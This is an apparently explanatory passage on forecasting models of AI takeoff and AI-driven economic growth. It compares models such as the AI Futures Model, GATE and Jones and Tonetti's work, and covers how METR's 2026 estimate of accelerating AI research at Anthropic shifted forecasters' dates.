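The older *AI 2027* model had values of b between 0.64 and 0.78. Its modellers calculated r roughly from a single guess about how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. For the new model, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range of ability on various measures. This gave a lower estimate of how fast taste improves, which accounts for most of the lower chance of a fast takeoff.

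More runs reach ASI within three years than have b below 1, so self-sustaining acceleration cannot explain all the fast takeoffs. The AI Futures Model also lets the company's compute keep growing. New chips raise effective compute directly and allow more experiments, without using up the easier software ideas.

To illustrate the effect, the table below again shows the time for ten doublings of software efficiency, starting from a rate at which the first would take six months if the number of chips stayed fixed. It assumes that doubling the number of chips doubles research input.

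| b with fixed chips | Fixed chips | Chips grow 1.25-fold a year | Chips double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.2 | 13 years | 6.1 years | 3.3 years |

Growing compute helps most where software progress would otherwise slow down. If the number of chips is fixed, the slowest takeoff takes eight times as long as the fastest, but if it doubles every year, the slowest takes only about three times as long. The AI Futures Project similarly found that very slow takeoffs are less likely in its new model than in the *AI 2027* model, which held compute fixed.

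In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a delay to their model that makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A better training method improves the company's AI only after the company has used it in a training run, and the earlier version of the model did not properly account for that training.

If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth would take about a week. If training made every doubling take at least three months, all ten would take 34 months instead of 19. The same minimum would make no difference with b at 1.2, because every doubling would already take at least six months. The three-month minimum is an illustration, and faster training runs would reduce the delay.

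Lifland personally expected faster progress than his December model predicted. He put the chance of ASI within a year of AC at 30% and within three years at 60%. The model leaves out how AI could help design and produce chips and how it could affect the wider economy, both of which he thought could matter within a year or so. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

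### Why timelines and takeoff speed belong together

In the AI Futures Model, runs in which a superhuman coder arrives early tend to have a fast takeoff. Among Lifland's runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have b below 0.7, compared with 17% of all runs. Some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The modellers also assumed that the speed at which AI's coding improves is correlated with the speed at which its research taste improves.

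Compute growth also links a later AC to a slower takeoff. A visitor to the model's website noticed that switching from a superexponential time-horizon trend to an exponential one lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to over four. To find the cause, a member of the modelling team compared two ways of delaying AC. With a nearly exponential trend, AC arrived in January 2040 and ASI followed four years and two months later. Lengthening the present doubling time instead gave AC in December 2039 and a takeoff of the same length. Takeoff is probably slower in both cases because compute grows more slowly in the model by 2040, so new chips add less to progress.

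Kokotajlo doubts the correlation because he thinks a late arrival of AC could bring an extremely fast takeoff. Companies would have accumulated far more compute by then, and he expects the first methods that reach the milestone to use compute inefficiently, which would leave room for rapid improvement.

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a lower compute requirement makes full automation arrive earlier and takeoff faster, while a narrower gap between 20% and 100% automation makes takeoff faster but delays full automation. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years through a narrower gap delays full automation by about three years.

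A single assumed correlation cannot represent all of these mechanisms, so it is better to vary the causes, as with the survey bias in the uplift example. Here the causes include the compute requirement, the future supply of chips and the inefficiency of the first successful methods.

Separate forecasts of when AC arrives and how long takeoff lasts do not show how the two combine. Suppose, for example, that AC is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and that takeoff to ASI is equally likely to last 1, 3 or 10 years.

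| Link between arrival and takeoff | Range of ASI dates | ASI before 2030 | ASI before 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 to 2050 | 11% | 44% |
| Early arrival with fast takeoff | 2029 to 2050 | 33% | 67% |
| Early arrival with slow takeoff | 2035 to 2041 | 0% | 33% |

In all three cases, the median date for AC is 2032 and the median takeoff lasts three years. Separate charts of arrival dates and takeoff lengths would look the same in each case, but the chance of superintelligence before 2030 ranges from zero to one in three.

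## Models of economic growth

In some economists' models of advanced AI, US economic growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, while in others it passes 30% a year once AI can do all human work. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another, how much work people will always have to do, how long adoption takes, and whether AI speeds up research in every field.

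### How AI enters the equations

Most of these models treat the economy as a long list of tasks, much as the takeoff models treat research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a version in which machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest:

Y = A · [f · (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) · (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is capital (machines, including computers), L is labour and f is the automated share of tasks. Each automated task gets K/f of the capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) of the labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). Two more equations make the economy grow:

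yearly change in K = s · Y − δ · K

yearly change in A = A^φ · (research input)

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. The number φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. These equations can produce a small gain, faster steady growth or an explosion:

| What AI automates | What happens to growth |
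|---|---|
| A fixed share of tasks, with σ below 1 | Output rises once, then growth returns to its old rate |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, with σ below 1 | Growth settles at a higher steady rate |
| All production, while technology keeps improving | Growth keeps rising but is finite on any date |
| All research, with φ above 0 | Output becomes infinite at a finite date |

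In the first case, the tasks that people still do limit the gain, as they do in the ceiling formula for automated research. In the second, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If AI automates a fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth rises by θ/(1 − σ). For example, automating 2% a year with σ = 0.5 adds 4 percentage points. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated share approaches 100% while capital's share of income stays around one third, because automated goods become cheap and people spend relatively little on them.

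When machines do all production, output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, and capital can grow without more workers. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and people invest 20% of output. Capital then grows 8% a year before wear and tear. If technology doubles the output of each machine, capital grows 16% a year. Automating research increases growth even more, because machines then improve the technology that makes them productive.

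The results in the table change if σ is 1 or more. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is exactly 1, output can become infinite with only half of production and half of research automated, if ideas raise output strongly enough. If σ is above 1 in research, human researchers are no longer essential, and accumulating capital is enough for an explosion. The economist William Nordhaus called this general kind of runaway growth a "supply-side singularity". *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with complementary tasks, because in its model more data and capital let machines take over more tasks until labour hardly matters.

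### GATE: from investment to output and back

*GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model, combines this kind of economy with a compute-based timeline. A planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. Chips and research raise effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI to do more tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on tasks AI can already do. This raises output, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

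Epoch AI's documentation gives a default for every input. These are among the most important:

| Input | Default | Range or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train an AI that can do every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41, from Cotra's anchors |
| Part of the remaining compute gap over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 (σ about 0.6) | −5 to −0.2 |
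| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Published estimates from 0.5 to 5 |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson's estimate |
| Largest possible gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 100-fold to a trillion-fold |
| Compute to run one AI worker for a year | 10^15 FLOP for the easiest task, 10^24 for the hardest | 100 times higher or lower |
| Importance of land and other fixed resources | None | Users can add it |

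The simulation starts in 2025 with about 10% of tasks automated. At that point, the largest training run uses 10.8 orders of magnitude less compute than full automation requires. By default, the automated share rises only over the last 55% of this gap, so it starts rising after compute has grown by about five orders of magnitude and reaches 100% after about six more. Letting AI systems think for longer can cover up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the gap.

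GATE's main results are qualitative. Investment, automation and output reinforce one another, and growth can accelerate before AI can do every task. Epoch AI says the simulations are not its forecasts and that their "quantitative predictions are substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The solver can make errors for some inputs, and early investment in the model can differ greatly from actual investment. These cautions also apply to GATE's 2034 date.

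Some of the model's assumptions make growth too slow and others make it too fast. General technology, A, stays constant, so AI never speeds up research on medicines or materials. Epoch AI left this effect out partly because it would often make output infinite, which the solver cannot handle. Leaving it out excludes some of the fastest outcomes. In the other direction, the planner knows how automation will unfold and counts all the benefits of research, including those a private company could not capture. Optional settings weaken these last two assumptions.

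Another setting controls whether workers move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Suppose ρ is −0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour for one third of tasks. Effective labour rises 2.25-fold if none of the displaced workers move and 3.4-fold if they all do. With GATE's default capital share of 35%, output rises 1.7-fold or 2.2-fold respectively, before any new capital is added.

Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt's review of GATE, shows that it can be hard to reach a different view by changing a model's inputs. When he ran the 95th-percentile scenario on the website, the results were "much less aggressive than my median takeoff". His main objection was that GATE effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He thought such AI might speed up chip factories and research in ways the inputs could not represent. However, he had spent only about three hours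 on the review and had trouble with the website.

Some of GATE's preset scenarios set parameters together to their 95th-percentile values. If the inputs are independent, setting them all to fast values gives a result far more extreme than the fastest 5% of random runs. This result was still slower than Greenblatt's median, which suggests a disagreement about model structure.

Epoch AI thinks the compute requirement, the width of the automation range and the returns to research matter most, but it bases this on experience with the model. In the documentation, it promises a formal sensitivity analysis later.

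### Small gains and weak links

At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives two reasons why such estimates can be small: firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most evidence of cost savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

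In a rough calculation, if AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of output, output rises by about 0.75% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. If the tasks are worth half of all output, the gain is about 0.7% a year. Broader use therefore creates a gap as large as the one between the two published estimates. Neither case comes near 30%, because a one-off saving of 15% would raise output by at most 15 to 20% even if it applied to everything.

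Jones and Tonetti allow much larger changes, but growth in their model still accelerates slowly. They set σ at 0.3, so tasks are strong complements and the slowest-improving ones are "weak links" that hold back output. The largest immediate gain from unlimited productivity in tasks with a share c of output is:

output after / output before = (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1% with a σ of 0.3 and by 2% with a σ of 0.5. Cognitive work is about one third of output, and unlimited productivity in all of it would raise output by less than 20% with a σ of 0.3, raise it by 50% with a σ of 0.5, and multiply it by 3.4 with a σ of 0.75.

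This calculation holds the other tasks fixed. If all the freed workers moved to other tasks and were equally useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and automating a third of the economy with a σ of 0.3 would raise output by 78%. Moving an office worker into nursing or electrical work takes time, so the true gain over a few years is probably between the two estimates.

To study the longer run, Jones and Tonetti modeled machines that improve and take over more tasks, in research as well as production. They fitted the model to US history since 1950. Because official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

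If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The only important difference between the two versions is how much faster machines improve than people at the same tasks, which is 3.6 percentage points a year in the first and 9.5 in the second.

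These numbers are still changing. The February 2026 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between machines and other sources of productivity growth at 5 points or more. The March version gives at least 3 points, on a slightly different measure. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 had been revised from just under 10% to 13% by May.

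Jones and Tonetti also derive a number, Φ, that determines whether growth eventually explodes when human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Their approximation is:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that firms initially automate each year. With the historical x of 1.7%, the approximation puts Φ just below 1 and the full formula gives 0.95. Growth then climbs over centuries towards 19% a year. But in the approximation, an x of 1.75% would reach the threshold, and ChatGPT's estimates of historical automation are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%.

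A model can cross the mathematical threshold for explosive growth and still forecast nearly ordinary growth for several decades. For example, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 while keeping x at 1.7% gives a Φ of 1.3. In the simplest equation with that Φ, growth that starts at 2% is only 2.9% after 50 years and takes 167 years to become infinite.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) instead assumes faster automation. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slow version implies the 2040s or later, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak links, the low σ matters much less. With a σ of 0.3, growth of 30% from automation alone would require AI to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical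 rate that Jones and Tonetti measured. General-purpose robots could make that possible.

### The case for growth of 30%

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. They consider this about as likely as not by 2100. Two of their arguments assume AI that can replace workers almost everywhere, while another assumes only partial automation.

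If companies can buy AI workers as they buy machines, the workforce can grow as fast as investment allows. In a model with fixed technology, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of one AI worker is below:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate, s, of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated almost exactly that cost from 2023 chip prices and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the formula implies growth of only about 6%. If chip prices halve every 2.5 years, the rate they cite, the cost would return to $15,000 in about eight years. The estimate excludes the robot bodies that AI would need for physical work.

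GATE's average runtime compute is similar to Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the brain. Its default for the hardest tasks is 33 times their figure, but most tasks need far less. If every task employs the same number of workers, the average is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP a year, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the brain. Runtime compute is therefore unlikely to be the main difference between the two models.

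Their second argument adds research. They cite evidence that US productivity rises with research effort to the power of 0.32, so doubling the effort eventually raises productivity by 25%. If AI can also do the research, growth accelerates as long as the returns to scale from AI workers and capital are above 0.68, meaning that doubling both raises output by at least 60%. Most estimates of these returns are well above 0.68. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the earlier table, which requires φ to be above 0, because machines do the production as well as the research.

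The third argument needs neither full automation nor faster research. If AI does 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output can eventually rise 100-fold under the ceiling formula. Output would grow 30% a year if this rise were spread evenly over 17 or 18 years, and less than 10% a year if it were spread over 50. The calculation assumes unlimited AI labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, which would add under 3% to a world labour force of 3.6 billion.

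Erdil and Besiroglu also think growth would come late in the process. If AI automates 1% of all tasks every year and σ is 0.5, automation adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth at the start, 4 when half the tasks are left and 20 when a tenth are left. If AI instead automates a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, as in the work of Aghion and colleagues, growth is steady. "Automation continues at its current pace" could describe either case, so a modeller who writes only that leaves open whether growth explodes.

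### Sixteen specifications

Placed side by side, the published models differ in several inputs at once:

| Model | Elasticity, σ | Tasks AI eventually does | What slows adoption | Does AI speed up research? | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 0.3 | 97% to 100% | Machines improve gradually | Yes | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | 0.3 | 97% to 100% | Machines improve quickly | Yes | Almost 10% in 2040 |
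| GATE defaults | 0.6 | 100% | Cost of adding chips and capital | Only for chips and AI software | No endorsed forecast |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | 1, between labour and capital | 100% | Nothing | No | 30% if an AI worker costs $15,000 |

GATE, like Erdil and Besiroglu, bases its values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on a review that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti show that the two elasticities differ when firms can also change which tasks they automate. Such changes make capital and labour look easier to substitute, so the review's range may be too high for σ.

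A simple grid can separate the effects. Suppose that AI labour is unlimited, people move to the remaining tasks, and firms adopt AI evenly over D years. Average growth from AI, as a continuous rate, is then:

growth = m · ln(1/(1 − f)) / ((1 − σ) · D)

The number m is 1 if AI doesn't affect research. If research spending stays a fixed share of output and the power of 0.32 is right, each gain in output funds more research, which raises output again, and m is 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. This is a high estimate because it counts all the eventual benefits of research as arriving during the adoption period. The table gives the results as yearly percentages and excludes growth from other sources.

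| Final automated share | σ | 50 years | 50 years, with research | 10 years | 10 years, with research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6% | 9% |
| One third | 0.6 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 7% | 10% | 39% | 62% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 12% | 18% | 78% | 133% |

In this illustration, growth reaches 30% only when automation is broad and adoption is fast. Raising the automated share from one third to 90% multiplies the growth rate by 5.7, and shortening adoption from 50 years to 10 multiplies it by 5. Raising σ multiplies it by 1.75, and adding research multiplies it by 1.47. The automated share accounts for 50% of the variance in the logarithm of the growth rate, adoption for 43%, σ for 5% and research for 2%.

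That ranking depends on the assumptions. If nobody moves to the remaining tasks, growth in the slowest case falls from 1.2% to about 0.35% a year, and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies growth by 3.5. The research effect is small here because people still do some of the work, but with full automation it can turn steady growth into explosive growth.

The evidence on adoption is mostly historical. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. These periods include the time engineers needed to make the technology good enough, so they overstate how long firms would take to adopt AI that already works. AI could also help firms reorganise, which electricity could not.

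Peak growth also depends heavily on whether firms adopt AI one after another or all at once after a wait. If every firm waited ten years and then adopted it over the next ten, the wait would delay growth but not slow it. A parameter called "adoption delay" can mean either the wait or the gradual spread from firm to firm.

### Whether history can settle it

Average US income has grown about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, despite electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is not 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that enormous progress in one kind of task need not speed up the whole economy, but weaker evidence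 about AI that can do almost every task, because no earlier technology could.

Steady growth also has more than one explanation. New inventions may have little effect on the growth rate, or each may have arrived in time to stop growth from slowing. Jones and Tonetti's model matches the same US data from 1950 to 2023 whether automation always leaves people 3% of tasks, leaves them a share that shrinks towards zero, or eventually leaves them none. At the historical pace of automation, the three versions stay almost identical for the next 75 years. After that, growth falls to a low rate in one and explodes in another.

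Over the longer run, world economic growth accelerated until it levelled off in the twentieth century. Erdil and Besiroglu explain this with a model in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas once allowed the population to grow. In this model, growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and AI workers could restart the acceleration. But the ancient data are unreliable, and other economists put more weight on institutions such as law and property rights. The historical record is consistent with either a return to accelerating growth or continued growth of 2% a year.

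### Regulation, energy and physical work

Erdil and Besiroglu considered each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Governments could limit large training runs or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. To prevent explosive growth, such rules would have to last for decades in most of the world, even though countries that ignored them could gain a great deal. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology, but smugglers got both out. The smuggling shows that industrial secrets spread, but not that a country can't restrict a technology at home. Rules that required people to do a tenth of all tasks would greatly reduce the gains from AI if σ is low.

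Limits on energy and land would permit explosive growth, but only briefly. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the sunlight reaching Earth is about 1,100 times current energy use, and habitable land is about 67 times the built-up area. If energy and land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would exhaust the land in 16 years and the sunlight in 27. Aghion and colleagues raise the less obvious problem that some essential processes barely improve. When they wrote, computing speed had risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits how efficient power plants can become.

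Physical work seems the most serious obstacle, because automating the last tasks could take much longer than automating the first. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold, annual growth would average only 12% over 80 years, but 30% over 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30 to 40 years was about the slowest plausible transition, partly based on Cotra's and Davidson's compute estimates. Those estimates have little bearing on hands, batteries or factories. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night.

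These obstacles are not independent, because regulation, unreliable AI and slow robotics all leave some tasks to people, and all limit growth more when σ is low. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against multiplying the obstacles' separate probabilities. In a multiverse analysis, each specification should use one σ for all the obstacles and let them affect the final automated share and the adoption period together.

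### What output statistics would show

Even if AI transforms the economy, official statistics might not record growth of 30%. Statisticians can be slow to add new products, and measured output excludes much of the value people get from free services. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes another problem, the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which the statistics largely miss, so measured productivity can lag before it rises.

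Past errors in measuring economic growth were small compared with the differences between the models. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. Revisions to US output figures have also shown little systematic bias. Measurement errors could easily be as large as the contribution Acemoglu expected, which makes his estimate hard to check over a few years. To conceal growth of 30%, they would have to be hundreds of times larger than the error from leaving out free content.

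## Checking the published spreads against events

By early December 2026, no AI system had reached the milestones that these models forecast, so nobody could yet score the forecast dates. But the models also give values for things that people can observe sooner, such as the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of that pace at Anthropic. The estimate was much higher than the AI Futures Project's forecasters had expected, and they moved their dates earlier, in Lifland's case by at least two years.

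### How outcomes test a set of forecasts

The simplest check is whether the outcome falls inside the reported range. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, they contain about eight in ten outcomes. Very wide intervals pass this check too easily, so forecasters also use scoring rules that reward precision. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

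An observation can also change the weights of the specifications in a multiverse. By Bayes' rule:

new weight of specification i = w_i × L_i / (sum of w × L over all specifications)

Here w_i is the old weight and L_i is the probability of the observation if specification i is right. Filtering is a cruder version that sets L_i to 1 for specifications whose predictions are close enough to the observation and to 0 for the rest.

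The AI Futures Project's three modellers made their August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC) with one model structure, but each used their own parameter values and personal adjustments. Lifland and colleagues gave these percentiles:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
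| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval is just over three years wide, while Lifland's is 43 years wide. If AC arrives in 2029, all three intervals will contain it, so the first check will not show who forecast better.

The personal adjustments account for some of the differences. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He and Lifland moved their medians later to allow for unknown problems. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because its three ways of anchoring AC gave similar dates. The first big surprise after August was that progress was faster than expected, so allowing for unknown problems had moved the medians in the wrong direction.

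### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

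The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

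Readers can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

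In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests the acceleration was not confined to the last few weeks of METR's visit, but the same evaluators made both judgments from overlapping evidence.

METR's estimate also varies with the choice of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

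The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with no lasting change in the growth rate. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one.

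Forecasters need to know how much of the acceleration AI caused, because the rest might not grow as AI improves. As an illustration, the last column below shows the result if AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, calculated as 1 + 0.8 × (total − 1).

| Analysis | Total pace | Pace from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
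| METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| dprkay's jump and new trend | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.6 |

Lifland and colleagues settled on 1.7. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a pace that high less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If the figure for all developers is the right one, AI's contribution was at the top of Greenblatt's range and was not very surprising.

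### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

The pace of progress rises much less than uplift does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, faster software progress must provide all the acceleration. If software accounted for a fraction s of past growth on a logarithmic scale, it must then improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, which is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra rounded this to a range of 2 to 3.

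If labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to software progress, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months requires even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 in informal polls. That is close to Cotra's figure but only weak support for it, because such self-reports have been badly wrong before.

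An uplift of 10 is outside the grid of 27 specifications built earlier for August 2026. Run forward to the end of October, those specifications give coding uplifts between 1.25 and 5.9. Suppose an analyst treats 10 as a measurement of coding uplift with a standard error of a factor of two. Updating by Bayes' rule then raises the combined weight of the specifications with an August uplift of 4 from a third to 83%. The average wait for AC, counted from August, falls from 24 months to 15.

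If the analyst instead restarts the formula from an uplift of 10 at the end of October, with the same options for the other two inputs, the average wait from August is under eight months. Reweighting gives a later date because it can only shift weight towards the fastest options already in the grid, and none of them was fast enough. Analysts should therefore check whether an observation falls within the range the set covers before using it to choose among specifications.

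### Keeping only the runs that match

In the few runs of the AI Futures Model that did reach a pace of 1.7, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues compared this with several simple extrapolations:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
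| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gives a date in 2027, on the condition that software progress can keep accelerating without more chips.

The full model gives an earlier date than its simplified version, the straight-line extrapolation of taste, because it includes further speed-up from automation and because the runs that pass the filter usually start with better research taste. In the typical run that passes, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Filtering the runs to match an input that METR had estimated therefore changed one that nobody had observed.

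When Lifland and colleagues also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. A run can reach 1.7 in November by rising slowly for a long time or steeply for a short time, and the May requirement removes many of the steep runs. If AI added 0.2 to the pace in May and 0.7 in November, its contribution doubled about every 3.3 months. If it added only 0.1 in May, the doubling time would be 2.1 months. Both cases reach 1.7 in November, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

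After weighing these results, all the forecasters on the update expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The simple methods all give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is a useful check on the filtered model, but the methods are not independent. Most rely on Anthropic's internal figures or METR's interpretation of them, and those methods would give dates that are too early if Anthropic were unusual or its staff overestimated their uplift.

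### A wrong range or a wrong structure

Filtering assumes that the model's equations are right and that the modellers' only mistake was to give too little weight to the right parameter values. That may be true, since events with a 4% probability do happen. But the observation is also evidence that something other than the parameter values is wrong.

Suppose an analyst was 90% confident in the model's structure and thought that, if the structure was wrong, there was a 30% chance of seeing a pace of 1.7 or more. After the observation, confidence in the structure falls to:

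(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 55%

These figures are illustrative, but the update is large even for someone who trusted the model. A filter that uses only runs of the old model leaves out the other 45%, which could be split between structures with faster progress and structures in which the acceleration soon fades.

The model's input data may also be wrong. Nobody had updated its figures for the growth of compute and the human workforce since December 2025. In August, Halstead described them as rough and mentioned rumours that 2026 could bring above-trend progress from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If compute or staff grew faster than those figures, a filter will overstate how much of the acceleration came from AI.

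Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the parameters and the equations. Their leading candidates include how the model treats coding shortly before AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions, so it is unclear whether different parameter values would have been enough without changing the old model's equations.

More observations could help distinguish between the explanations. If only the parameter range was wrong, one new set of values should fit the pace of progress, the reported uplift and the growth in benchmark scores together. If each of these needs different values, the problem is more likely to be in the model's structure. The test is weak because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and the filter uses at most two observations, so many different settings can match both.

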